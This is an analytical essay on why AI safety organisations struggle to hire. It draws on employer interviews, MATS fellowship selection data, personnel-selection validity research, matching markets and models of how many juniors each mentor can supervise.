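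But years of experience may describe the shortage poorly. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) summarises answers from 38 leaders of organisations working on AI. They had most trouble finding people who could be great chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI. Several said that one to three years of building a relevant skill, plus a BlueDot course or a fellowship, could be enough to get hired for work outside technical research. 80,000 Hours told its readers that they didn't need ten years' experience.

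This was a newsletter for job hunters, so there was some reason to make it encouraging, and it didn't count how many leaders gave each answer. Still, a 27-year-old who speaks Mandarin and understands AI policy would have scarce skills despite their age. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* similarly reports that the hiring managers wanted people who could lead work independently and cared deeply about AI risk, and that they accepted a few impressive projects as evidence in place of a long career.

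Employers often want both experience and commitment to the field's mission, which seldom go together. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek writes that employers looking for senior operations staff mostly find juniors who share the mission and seniors who don't. She has heard that many openings for generalists, who run organisations and programmes rather than do research, attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. If a tenth of applicants had the experience, a tenth had the commitment, and the two were unrelated, only one in a hundred would have both. Out of 500 applicants, that would leave about five, some of whom might still be unable to do the job.

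### Eight months and eight stages

Two people who were trying to move into AI safety conducted two rounds of interviews about hiring and published the results in 2026. For the first round, they contacted about 20 organisations, and 12 replied. They completed seven interviews, two with the same person, and received one written answer. The participants were senior staff, mostly at governance or field-building organisations.

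The second round of interviews included 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field and seven leaders and recruiters inside it. The applicants had worked for 15 years on average, in areas such as government, law, technology and consulting. Most came through the first article, which had described how hard it was for outsiders to get in, so people who had found it easy had less reason to respond. The interviews were mainly about operations and management, so they are better evidence about chiefs of staff than about interpretability researchers.

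One organisation received 670 applications for a single special projects post. An applicant for a job managing a small team went through eight stages over eight months, including two work tests that took eight hours in total, several interviews with leaders and a work trial. Another applicant completed weeks of tests, then met a final interviewer who did not know the earlier work.

Application numbers exaggerate employers' choice. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum estimated that more than 800 of roughly 1,200 applications for one job were hopeless, because some people apply to everything. AI has made this worse. Recruiters told the interviewers that some CVs matched the job description too closely to be believable, and one recruiter found on calls that applicants could not discuss the experience they had listed. In the matching function, AI increases applications without increasing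 the number of seekers, and it lowers match efficiency because employers learn less from each application.

The employers disagreed about how good the other applicants were. One hiring manager regularly found at least 20 candidates in a round who were clearly good enough to go on to the next stage. At another organisation, people with impressive CVs did badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did well. Both accounts are compatible with unfilled posts, because candidates can be good enough to advance without being good enough to hire.

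Many employers therefore rely on people they know. In the first round, four participants said personal connections were their most common way of hiring, and all but one of the others implied the same. The leader of a small, established research organisation said finding operations staff was not one of its main problems, since it had filled its last opening through a referral.

That leader may have been right about that organisation, but referrals also distort the picture of the field. A post that an employer can fill through a referral may never be advertised. Advertised posts are disproportionately those that the network could not fill, so they may be unusually hard to fill. Outsiders then compete for these posts and conclude that no employer wants them.

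Outsiders also struggle to show what they can do. Three organisations in the second round had difficulty judging credentials from outside the field, and nine applicants did not know which signals mattered. Five people involved in hiring described questions that were meant to assess values but tested familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate had attended. Someone who has run a government department for twenty years may care just as much about AI risk and still fail these questions.

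Seven of the 18 applicants at some point felt they could not keep trying, and five put their effort into their own projects. The interviewers did not separate people who had already found work from those still looking, so these figures do not measure how many applicants failed to find work.

### Why employers would rather wait

An employer with a vacancy can reject a good applicant and still be making a sensible decision. Let p be the probability that an applicant would turn out well, G the value of a good hire, B the damage done by a bad one, and W the value of waiting for someone better. All are measured against leaving the post empty for good. The employer should make an offer only if

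pG − (1 − p)B > W, which means p > (B + W)/(B + G).

Suppose that a good hire is worth 100 units, a bad one is worth minus 100 and waiting is worth 60. The employer then needs to be at least 80 per cent sure that an applicant would do well before hiring her. The employer rejects an applicant with a 70 per cent chance, although most applicants like her would have been good. A colleague's strong recommendation might raise her chance to 85 per cent and get her the job without changing her abilities.

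The 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders MATS interviewed in late 2025 put most weight on having worked with a candidate or on a trusted colleague's opinion. They felt they could not risk hiring mistakes, partly because senior staff had so little time to supervise anyone. Academic references were less useful because professors tend to describe every student as brilliant.

In small organisations B can be very large, because one bad head of operations can delay everyone else's work. But W ought to be small for anyone who expects dangerous AI within a few years. If waiting is worth 20 instead of 60, the employer need only be 60 per cent sure, and the applicant with a 70 per cent chance gets the job. Some of the professionals interviewed found it odd that a field so willing to take risks with grants would leave a post empty for months to avoid a hiring mistake. A recruiter from financial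 services, commenting on the second article, wrote that his industry treated bad hires as a normal part of doing business and worried more about leaving posts open.

Employers also disagree about how quickly outsiders can learn. Several participants in the first round thought that a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety for most generalist roles within weeks. One organisation hired someone with no background in the field to deal with outside institutions, and that person picked up the context in weeks and made the organisation much more efficient. This is one success reported by the employer who made the hire, and nobody counted how many similar hires failed.

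A former head of AI Safety Australia and New Zealand, a community organisation, thought that people who made such claims had low standards, unless the newcomer got a lot of individual mentoring. He accepted that an accountant might only ever need to do accounting. But someone who will be promoted needs to understand the different ways people in the field see the problem, and another employer might later hire the newcomer for a job that needs judgement they lack.

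People disagree partly because they have different jobs in mind. Zurek distinguishes finance and legal work, which organisations can usually give to outsiders, from programme management, which usually needs someone who knows the field. Whether outsiders can manage researchers is disputed. One participant in the first round thought a strong project manager would struggle to do so without a background close to research, while another thought seniority mattered more. Employers could test this by comparing outsiders and insiders in the same role after a year, but there seems to be no published comparison.

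### Sharing what employers already know

Much of what an employer learns about an applicant is lost when it rejects her. Application forms often have a box that lets the employer share her details with other organisations. One person who applied for dozens of operations jobs ticked the box every time, but never heard from another organisation as a result.

Some sharing of runners-up does happen privately. The head of a firm that runs recruitment for effective altruist organisations gets three to five emails a month asking for candidates, and usually sends the names of runners-up who have agreed to it. High Impact Professionals, which helps experienced people move into such work, has started recording on candidates' profiles where they were finalists. Zurek suggests that fellowships could let applicants who narrowly missed a place at one go straight to an interview at another. She points out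 that MATS and Astra can look alike but select for different people, so a rejection from one doesn't predict a rejection from the other.

Sharing lists of rejected applicants between employers takes little effort and is probably worth doing. It will help most when an employer had two excellent finalists for one post, and less when no applicant met the employer's standard, because a list of people who fell short at one organisation is not very attractive to another.

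Employers interviewed by MATS wanted mentors to write a standard evaluation of each fellow, covering qualities such as independence and research taste (the ability to pick promising problems). This could give a fellow without connections something close to a personal recommendation. Some employers also suggested four-week work trials, which would let programmes assess four to five times as many people as longer fellowships do, but would lose the research that fellows would have produced in the longer format.

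A common application would go further, with one form for many employers. *Brief Presentation and Considerations for an EA Common Application* reports that a major effective altruist grantmaker nearly funded one, with three staff on salaries close to six figures, before the founder left for personal reasons. The same recruiter later surveyed several dozen organisations about a version that would also screen applicants. About 20 said they would use it, at least for operations roles, but would also keep running their own application rounds. He estimated that it would save them 500 to 1,350 hours a year in total but take more hours than that to run.

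His estimate left out the applicants' time. If 300 people apply for the same five operations jobs and spend half an hour on each application, they spend 750 hours in total. A single form would reduce that to 150 hours. The 600 hours saved on those five jobs alone are more than the lower estimate of what employers would save in a year. Employers have no particular reason to count this time, which is one argument for a funder to pay for the service.

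However, an easier form also brings in more applicants, many of whom would suit none of the jobs. A harder form can put off good applicants. On one hiring platform that began with a work test, only 47 per cent of people submitted it. The rest would include good applicants too busy to do unpaid tests, as well as careless ones.

The US government used to have something like a common application for recent graduates. Candidates for its Presidential Management Fellowship sat a single national assessment, and those who passed could take a two-year paid post at any federal agency that wanted them. But those agencies were all part of one employer, whereas AI safety organisations would have to choose to trust one another's assessments. Those surveyed about the common application worried about relying on a single screener.

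### Signals and a central match

When applying takes almost no effort, an application is weak evidence that someone really wants the job. One way to address this is to let applicants signal special interest to only a few employers. The American Economic Association lets each new economist on the job market send two such signals. An employer who receives one knows that the candidate chose them over many others. AI safety fellowships could do the same through a shared form.

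Signals of interest would help a programme that hesitates to pick people who are likely to go elsewhere, and applicants can't get round the limit on signals by using AI to write more applications. Signals would help METR much less, because its problem is finding researchers who are good enough, and a signal doesn't show ability.

The most complete remedy is a central match. Since 1952, a central match has placed graduates of American medical schools in hospital residencies, the paid training posts that follow a medical degree. Applicants and hospitals hold interviews and then submit rankings of each other. The current algorithm first tries to place each applicant at her first choice. Each hospital provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest, up to its number of places, and rejects the others, who move on to their next choices. This continues until every applicant has a place or has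 run out of choices.

The result is stable, meaning no applicant and hospital would both prefer each other to what they got. Imagine two non-profits, X and Y, with one post each. Ana and Ben both prefer X, while X prefers Ben and Y is happy with either. Without a central match, Y might make Ben an offer that expires before X finishes its interviews. If he takes it, X hires Ana. A central match would send Ben to X and Ana to Y.

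But in either case both posts are filled, and a third applicant whom neither employer considers good enough gets no post. Alvin Roth, an economist who later helped redesign the residency match, proved a more general result in 1986. If a hospital fails to fill its places in one stable matching, it gets exactly the same residents in every other stable matching. He was thinking of rural hospitals that young doctors avoided. Choosing a different stable matching would not send them more doctors. A central match can therefore fix problems caused by badly timed offers, but it can't fill a post when every applicant acceptable to the employer prefers to be somewhere else, or when there is no such applicant.

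An annual match would also be awkward for ordinary jobs. METR may need an engineer in March and a research lead in October, and it can't leave either job unfilled until the next match. Matching would suit fellowships better, since they admit groups on fixed dates and many people apply to several. The programmes would have to agree on a calendar, and the popular ones would have to join even though they have the least to gain.

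Whether a match would fill the fellowships' empty places depends on why they are empty. If a programme loses its chosen fellows to a late offer from Anthropic, a match might automatically replace them from the programme's own ranking, soon enough to fill the places. But it would still leave at least five places empty at a programme that ranked only 25 people for 30 places.

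## How well selection identifies capable people

A fellowship's acceptance rate does not show how many capable applicants it rejects, because the rate depends only on the number of places and applications. Suppose a programme has 100 places and 2,000 applicants, an acceptance rate of 5 per cent. If 100 of the applicants could do the research, the programme might admit all of them, but if 800 could, it must reject at least 700.

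The most detailed data on this come from MATS (2026), a set of 31 short analyses of how the programme chose its fellows. The analyses are on a website that is separate from MATS's own and names no author. Its notes on method mention a CLAUDE.md file and "project memory", which suggests that an AI coding assistant did much of the work. But the analyses use applications and mentors' ratings that an outsider could not see, and MATS's public pages broadly agree with them. MATS gives its acceptance rate as about 4 to 7 per cent, and MATS's *Summer 2026* gives the size of that cohort as 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The written summaries sometimes contradict the tables beside them, and the tables are more reliable.

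Completed applications rose from 878 for the seventh cohort to 2,210 for the tenth, in summer 2026, according to MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*. If MATS had offered 120 places both times, its acceptance rate would have fallen from 14 to 5 per cent, even if every extra applicant was unqualified. But MATS also added places. MATS's *Summer 2025* lists 98 fellows, 6.7 per cent of that cohort's 1,454 applications.

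MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* follows the summer 2026 applicants, after removing duplicates:

| Stage | Applicants | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached mentor review | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got a test, an interview or a ranking | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

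The 63 people whom mentors ranked but who got no offer went on a waiting list. MATS therefore ran out of places before its mentors ran out of people they were willing to take, unlike the fellowships that leave places empty. And 189 is a minimum. A mentor with room for two fellows has little reason to rank twenty, and no mentor reviewed the other 1,399 applicants. (The site is inconsistent about how many people reached review. Another page counts 1,059, and the general description says about 600.)

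### How many good applicants a good test misses

Selection validity is the correlation between applicants' scores at selection and their later performance. It is 0 if the scores are no help in predicting performance, and 1 if they rank applicants exactly in order of later performance. A false rejection occurs when selectors reject someone who would have done well.

Even quite a valid test produces many false rejections when places are few. Take 2,203 applicants and 126 offers, as at MATS, and assume that scores and later performance both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of r between them. The top 5.7 per cent on either scale are then those more than 1.579 standard deviations above the average. If X is the score and Y is later performance, the share of the truly best 126 who get an offer is

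P(X > 1.579 and Y > 1.579) ÷ 0.057.

The answers depend on the validity, and the validities in this table are invented:

| Validity (r) | Share of the best 126 who get an offer | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.7% | 7 |
| 0.3 | 15.5% | 19 |
| 0.5 | 25.7% | 32 |
| 0.7 | 40.5% | 51 |

At a validity of 0.5, the programme admits only 32 of the best 126 applicants and rejects the other 94. Still, about 87 per cent of the people it admits would do better than the median applicant, compared with about half under a lottery. Its staff may therefore be satisfied with the fellows and see no sign that they rejected most of the best applicants.

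The 94 are also hard to find. They make up only 4.5 per cent of the 2,077 rejected applicants, so an employer who hired at random from that group would rarely pick one of them. The model only ranks applicants, so it doesn't show whether the 126th best, or even the tenth, is good enough to do useful research.

### The score that decided whom mentors saw

At MATS the largest cut came at the second stage, where a language model graded the applications and the programme combined the grades into one score between 0 and 4. For empirical research, which three-quarters of applicants chose, MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* gives the formula as

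score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills.

Half of the technical grade came from machine-learning engineering, and the rest from software engineering and maths. MATS also multiplied the research grade by 0.85 if the applicant's experience was in an adjacent field and by 0.6 if it was in a distant one.

For example, an imaginary applicant with 3 for research, 3 for technical execution and 2 for soft skills would score 2.85, or 2.25 if her research had been in a distant field. Applicants who reached mentor review averaged 2.46, so the adjustment would move her from above that average to below it. The adjustment may be right for a twelve-week project, but it counts against the outsiders whom people in the field say they want.

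MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* compares the composite scores of applicants whom mentors ranked with those of applicants they didn't. Among all 1,683 empirical applicants, a randomly chosen ranked applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one 82% of the time (an AUC of 0.82). Among the 791 who reached mentor review, the figure was 68%. Guessing would give 50%.

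The first figure overstates the score's accuracy, because the score helped determine which applications mentors received, and mentors could not rank the people whose applications they never saw. The second figure understates it, because it leaves out many of the weakest applicants, who would have been the easiest to tell apart from the rest. Both figures measure only how well the score agrees with choices mentors made before any fellow had done the work.

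The same page divides the empirical applicants into fifths by score. Its text says that the lowest three-fifths "essentially never" reached review, but its table shows otherwise:

| Score | Reached mentor review | Ranked, of those reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 16% | 5% |
| Second fifth | 30% | 9% |
| Middle fifth | 31% | 10% |
| Fourth fifth | 58% | 14% |
| Highest fifth | almost 100% | 29% |

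If there had been no cut and mentors had reviewed everyone, they would have ranked roughly 80 more applicants than the 147 they did. This assumes they would have ranked the extra applicants at the same rate as those they reviewed from the same fifth. The estimate is probably too high. Low scorers who reached review often did so for another reason, such as an automated recommendation to a particular mentor, so they were probably better than the low scorers who weren't reviewed.

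In MATS's *B6 — How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?*, mentors ranked 19 per cent of applicants in the lowest tenth by composite percentile and 38 per cent of those in the highest. A cut-off at the 30th percentile would have removed 32 of the 130 ranked applicants in that table, about a quarter. The paper nevertheless recommends rejecting everyone in roughly the bottom third of those who now reach review, on the grounds that they have almost no chance.

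Direct evidence of false rejection is scarce because programmes do not usually find out how rejected applicants would have performed. One small exception comes from MATS, where a mentor runs his own training phase that included 14 people who had failed the central score. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that eight of the 14 (57 per cent) were later ranked, compared with 19 per cent of all empirical applicants who reached review. Weeks of working together may have revealed ability that the score had missed, or mentors may prefer people they already know, but a sample of 14 is too small to tell which.

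Mentors also want different things. Interpretability mentors gave more weight to maths and research skills, while AI control mentors gave more to software engineering and soft skills. MATS's *D2 — How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compares the central score with how 25 mentors or mentor groups ranked their applicants. The correlations range from −0.60 to +0.88. Most of these lists had ten names or fewer, so chance alone would spread the correlations widely. Even so, selecting on a single score is bound to exclude some people who would have suited one mentor well.

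MATS matched accepted applicants with mentors reasonably well. Of the 108 applicants who accepted an offer, 40 got their first choice of mentor and 66 (61 per cent) got one of their top three, according to MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*. Another 18 had no ranking on record for the mentor they joined, often because they had submitted no list. Excluding them, the top-three share is 73 per cent. These figures omit applicants who turned down an offer, some of whom may have done so because they disliked the match.

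### Predicting how fellows turn out

During the programme, mentors rate each fellow's domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. The summer 2026 fellows had no ratings when the analyses were made, but the four cohorts before them did. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* measures how well application data predicted the average rating in the last three of those cohorts, using R², the share of the variation in ratings that the data account for:

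| Cohort | Fellows | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 57 | 0.077 |
| Eighth | 67 | 0.339 |
| Ninth | 55 | 0.264 |

The page's summary gives the share of variance explained as less than 25 per cent, which is wrong for two of the three cohorts. But the table makes the predictions look better than they were. The analysis fitted nine predictors to the eighth and ninth cohorts, and in groups that small, nine columns of random numbers would be expected to give an R² of about 0.14 and 0.17 respectively. The seventh cohort had fewer predictors, and its R² of 0.077 is about what chance would produce.

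A simpler comparison suggests that human judgement helped predict ratings. In MATS's *C5 — Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, four scores from human reviewers explained 16 per cent of the variation in the eighth cohort's ratings and 18 per cent in the ninth's. Counts of skills a language model extracted from the same applicants' CVs explained 5 and 6 per cent, hardly more than random numbers would. These counts were a crude version of the method MATS used in 2026, so the comparison is not a fair test of the full score.

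All of these figures cover only people who got in, so they are affected by range restriction. Selection removes most of the low scorers, which narrows the spread of scores and makes validity look lower than it was among all applicants. If a programme took the top 5.7 per cent strictly by a score with a validity of 0.5, the correlation among its entrants would be only 0.21, and R² would fall from 0.25 to less than 0.05. MATS's figures are less distorted than that because its mentors also used tests and interviews. Small samples make the application data look more predictive than they are, while range restriction has the opposite effect, and it is unclear from these data which effect is larger.

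The same problem affects MATS's result on CodeSignal, a commercial coding test. The test predicted admission fairly well in three cohorts (AUC 0.70 to 0.78). Among admitted applicants, its correlations with mentors' ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02, according to MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*. The page concludes that the test does not predict performance and that MATS should drop it or give it less weight.

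The results suggest that coding scores are of little use for choosing between people who are already strong candidates, but the results can't show whether the test usefully removes people who would have struggled. Someone admitted with a weak coding score has usually impressed the selectors in some other way, such as with a strong publication record. Among entrants, low coding scores therefore go together with other strengths, which can hide a real benefit of coding skill.

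Fellows with a reference from an AI safety organisation were rated slightly higher than those without one. In the ninth cohort, the 32 with such a reference had an average rating of 7.65 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the other 54. The reference added no predictive value once reviewers' scores were taken into account (MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*). The analysis recorded only where the referee worked, so a lukewarm letter would have counted the same as an enthusiastic one. It therefore doesn't test the value of trusted colleagues' opinions, which employers rely on heavily.

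Mentors' ratings are a rough measure of performance. MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* reports that a single underlying factor accounts for 60 to 69 per cent of the variation in the four ratings. If the ratings were unrelated, it would account for about a quarter, so mentors seem mostly to be recording one overall impression. The average rating also stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 over four cohorts, although the selection process changed. MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* takes this as a sign that the new process brought no visible improvement. But if mentors judge fellows against others they have known, the average would stay the same even if the whole cohort got better.

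In an earlier evaluation, of the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS reported that mentors thought 77 per cent of the fellows they assessed could produce a paper for a top conference within a year, but only 41 per cent could get a job offer from an AI safety team. Someone can meet a fellowship's standard and still fall short of an employer's, so the number of people counted as capable depends on whose standard is used.

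### What works in other fields

MATS's difficulties are ordinary ones. Psychologists who study hiring have long collected estimates of validity for common methods, and the standard summary for two decades was one that Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published in 1998. In 2022, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argued that many of those estimates were much too high. The table shows the old and new values for some methods, as given in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023):

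| Method | 1998 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Most of the disagreement is about range restriction. Earlier researchers had estimated how much it lowered validity in studies of job applicants, then applied the same correction to all studies. But about 80 per cent of the studies tested people who already had the job and whom the employer had chosen in some other way. If an employer chose its staff by interview, for example, their scores on a later ability test would vary nearly as much as those of all applicants, so the validity estimate would need little correction. Sackett and colleagues calculated that the correction would usually be less than 10 per cent. *Revisiting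 Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) challenged the advice to leave such studies uncorrected, so the new values may not be final.

The four human review scores at MATS had a combined correlation of about 0.40 to 0.43 with mentors' ratings, similar to the figure for a structured interview. The comparison is loose, because the MATS figure comes from two small groups of entrants and the interview figure from many studies, but it gives no reason to think that MATS is unusually bad at choosing people. Employers can do better by combining methods. Sackett and colleagues tried every combination of five common methods and found an average validity of 0.47. Even at 0.5, a programme as selective as MATS would admit only a quarter of its best applicants.

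Validity varies a lot between workplaces. In about one setting in ten, the validity of a structured interview is below 0.18, so a safety organisation can't assume its own interviews are as good as the average. The low validity of years of experience suggests that an employer gains little by preferring a candidate with eight years' experience to one with five, though it doesn't mean that a recent graduate could run a research team.

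Work samples, in which applicants do part of the job, are less suitable for positions where people learn the job after they arrive, such as fellowships. A test of current skill may favour someone who has already done ARENA over someone who would overtake her in three months.

### Trials and mentor evaluations

Short tests are also now vulnerable to cheating with AI. In 2026 nearly 400 MATS applicants took a test of research judgement, in which they assessed a hypothetical project. It predicted mentors' rankings about as well as the central score did, with an AUC of 0.63 against 0.62 among the same people. But according to MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, 24 applicants flagged for misusing AI averaged 64.2, almost the same as the top group's 64.4, so any cheats whom MATS missed would have looked like some of its best candidates. Mentors ranked only three of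 the 24 flagged applicants.

MATS added standardised assessments to some tracks for autumn 2026 and says they test the skills most predictive of success. In the May analyses, no skill or qualification strongly predicted mentors' ratings in all three cohorts.

It is harder to fake several weeks of research than an application. Neel Nanda, a prominent interpretability researcher, uses a long trial to choose his MATS fellows. For summer 2026 he planned a five-week online phase for about 32 people, some of whom would go on to the full programme (DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025)). The trial gives him far more evidence than an application could, but only about the people admitted to it.

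The four-week work trials that some employers suggested to MATS would reach more people. Suppose MATS gave a trial to the 504 applicants with the highest scores, four times the number of offers it made. With a validity of 0.5 and the same bell-curve assumptions as before, about 77 of the best 126 applicants would get a trial, compared with the 32 who would get a place under the single cut. If the trials correctly identified two-thirds of those 77, the programme would end up with 51 of the best 126. Raising the application's validity from 0.5 to 0.7 would achieve the same, but no single method in the table above comes close to 0.7.

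Four-week trials for 504 people would take 2,016 weeks of fellows' time, compared with 1,512 weeks for 126 people on a twelve-week programme, and mentors would have to supervise all of it. The 378 people who did not continue would each have given up a month. Many applicants with jobs or children can't do that, so the programme would partly be selecting people for their free time.

Four weeks may also be too short to show whether someone can do research independently, which is what employers most want to judge. The employers MATS interviewed said even three months was often not enough to tell independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. Short trials therefore make more sense for jobs with a set research agenda, where an employer mainly needs to know whether someone can run experiments quickly and work with the team.

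The MATS extension could serve as a second, longer test. Fellows apply near the end of the twelve weeks, and MATS decides based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's work (MATS). MATS accepts about 80 per cent of applicants, so the extension currently filters out few people. An employer would learn more from the mentor's reasons than from knowing that a fellow got an extension.

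Standard mentor evaluations would pass those reasons on with little effort, and they are probably the best of these options to try first. But MATS already collects mentor ratings under four headings, and if mentors record one overall impression under all four, a form with ten headings might give employers no more information. With 100 mentors for 120 fellows, many mentors have only one or two people to compare, and one mentor may give an 8 where another would give a 7. Mentors who know that employers will read the form also have a reason to be generous, as professors do.

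MATS could reduce these problems by asking mentors to compare each fellow with everyone they have supervised, and by later checking those evaluations against the fellows' performance in their jobs. To measure how often it rejects capable applicants, it would have to admit some people it would normally turn away. It could give ten places in each cohort to applicants chosen at random from just below the cut-off, without telling mentors which fellows these were. Ten people would prove little, but after five cohorts MATS would have 50 to compare with its other fellows.

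## Mentors and managers as a limit on growth

An employer that could identify every capable applicant would still need somebody to supervise the people it hired. Many people in AI safety think this limits the field more than anything else. Their argument has three premises:

1. Newcomers need supervision before they can do useful research on their own.
2. Few people can supervise them.
3. Each of those people can supervise only a few newcomers well.

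If mentor capacity (the number of junior researchers whom senior researchers can supervise well) determines how many newcomers the field can take, more applicants will not mean more researchers.

The conclusion also depends on the seldom-stated assumption that supervisors already have as many juniors as they can handle. A senior researcher whose employer has stopped hiring may have time to supervise two juniors but have none. If many researchers are in her position, the field is wasting mentors as well as applicants.

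### Managers, experts and growing firms

The economist Edith Penrose made a similar argument about companies in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959). Managers hired from outside can get to know the business and their colleagues only by working there. The existing managers have to train them while also planning the expansion, so a company that grows too fast becomes less efficient. Penrose's limit is on the speed of growth, not the company's final size, because the new managers can train others once they know the job. Similarly, a safety team of ten could grow to a hundred, but probably not within a year.

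In *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), Luis Garicano explained how firms make the best use of experts. Workers solve common problems themselves and pass the rest to someone who knows more. This expert can support more workers if each brings her fewer problems.

A simple version of this applies to research. Suppose that a junior meets m problems a week and solves a share q of them alone, and that each of the others takes h hours of a senior's time. A senior with H hours a week for supervision can support

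n = H/(mh(1 − q))

juniors. With invented numbers, let each junior meet 20 problems a week, let each question take half an hour, and let the senior have ten hours. If juniors solve half of their problems alone, she can support two of them. If they solve 80 per cent, she can support five.

This helps explain why employers reject people who could do good work. An applicant who needs a lot of help takes up time that could have gone to two or three more independent colleagues.

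Extra applicants can also help somewhat even when mentors are scarce, because employers can choose people who work more independently from a larger pool. The benefit is small. In the earlier bell-curve model of selection, with a validity of 0.5 and 126 places for 2,203 applicants, doubling the applicants would raise the average performance of those admitted by about 0.14 standard deviations, if the new applicants were as good as the old ones.

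### What employers wanted in 2024

MATS has twice interviewed people in the field about the staff they need. In *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams, Jones and colleagues reported on 31 anonymous interviews with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others. They set out to check a common claim that research leadership was the field's main bottleneck, and found it partly true, mostly for medium-sized organisations.

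The report sorts researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments on a set agenda, connectors create new agendas, and amplifiers manage and support other researchers. Ethan Perez is the report's main example of an iterator, and Paul Christiano is one of its connectors.

Iterators contribute ideas of their own. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS and helped write the report, gave his doctorate in quantum physics as an example when he spoke to the podcaster Jacob Haimes. He came up with new hypotheses and tested them, but within theories that other people had established.

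Different employers wanted different types:

| Employer or funder | Most wanted | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at frontier laboratories | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Funders of independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

The laboratories had a long list of experiments waiting for someone to run them. Small organisations usually existed to pursue their founder's ideas, so they had little use for a second person with a grand vision. One interviewee complained that there were already plenty of "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good. Founders could usually manage a handful of people themselves, but organisations approaching 20 staff badly needed managers.

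Several growing organisations preferred managers with good people skills to those with a strong research vision. In their experience, people with a strong vision tended to be worse at compromise, and existing leaders could supply the vision.

According to one of the interviewers, in the discussion below the report, interviewees would say they wanted 50 more iterators, ten amplifiers to manage them and one or two connectors. The interviewer thought each research agenda could absorb more than 100 iterators if there were enough managers and, less importantly, enough money.

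A member of Anthropic's interpretability team replied that the report still undervalued managers. The team had recently announced that manager was its most important open role, and that a lack of managers would probably limit its growth. It was struggling to find someone who had managed people in research or engineering and was enthusiastic about its agenda. This is only one team, but a real vacancy is better evidence of what the field needs than a general impression.

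### What had changed by late 2025

By late 2025, when MATS conducted 23 interviews, the shortage of supervisors seemed to affect technical organisations in general, including some with money to spend. Senior staff had no time to train anyone, so these organisations hired people who needed little supervision, most of them already experienced. The earlier report was more encouraging for beginners, as it described even inexperienced iterators as potentially very useful to a team with many experiments to run.

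Some large organisations had people who could supervise more staff, but internal headcount limits stopped them from hiring. The unstated assumption that supervisors are fully occupied was false for these organisations.

Interviewees also expected that within two to five years AI would reduce demand for juniors who carry out technical work. Senior engineers were getting much more out of AI coding tools, because they could tell when the code was badly designed. Juniors often accepted what the tool produced, and somebody later had to rewrite it.

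In Garicano's terms, AI could make mentors more or less scarce. If it answered half of the questions that juniors now bring to a senior, she could support twice as many juniors. If juniors used it to produce more work containing errors they couldn't spot, she would spend more time checking and could support fewer. An employer that stops hiring juniors saves its seniors' time now but will have fewer seniors later, because future mentors learn in junior jobs.

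Few organisations wanted to hire connectors in 2024. In late 2025 they still mostly wanted iterators, but a majority of technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the routine experiments. John Teichman, who carried out the second round of interviews, thought laboratories were starting to look for a mixture of the two.

But these interviews can't establish a trend. MATS chose the organisations both times, and the second round also covered governance, so some of the change may come from asking different people. Neither report gives the number of interviewees who held each view, and Teichman describes his report as a synthesis of impressions. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, he said that MATS had not formally checked. The forecasts deserve particular caution because the people interviewed in 2024 disagreed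 about what the field would need next.

Interviews with existing employers also leave out organisations that don't exist yet. One reader compared asking employers about connectors to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. A field could badly need new research agendas even if no current employer wanted to hire someone to create them.

MATS has an interest in the answers too, since it mostly trains iterators and mostly employs amplifiers, the two types that its 2024 report found in demand. Its view has also spread widely. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek warns that, outside grantmaking, her review relies heavily on material from MATS and Kidd. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), which calls research management a substantial bottleneck, reports a conversation with Kidd. Agreement among these sources is therefore weaker evidence than it looks,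 although BlueDot's separate interviews with hiring managers also supported MATS's view.

### How fast mentors can multiply

In an example with invented numbers, a field has 200 senior researchers who each supervise two juniors. Training takes three years, so about 133 of the 400 juniors finish each year. A quarter of them, about 33 people, join the seniors as mentors. A tenth of the seniors, 20 people, leave each year, so the field gains about 13 seniors a year and grows by roughly 7 per cent.

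In general, the yearly growth rate is

g = sc/T − d,

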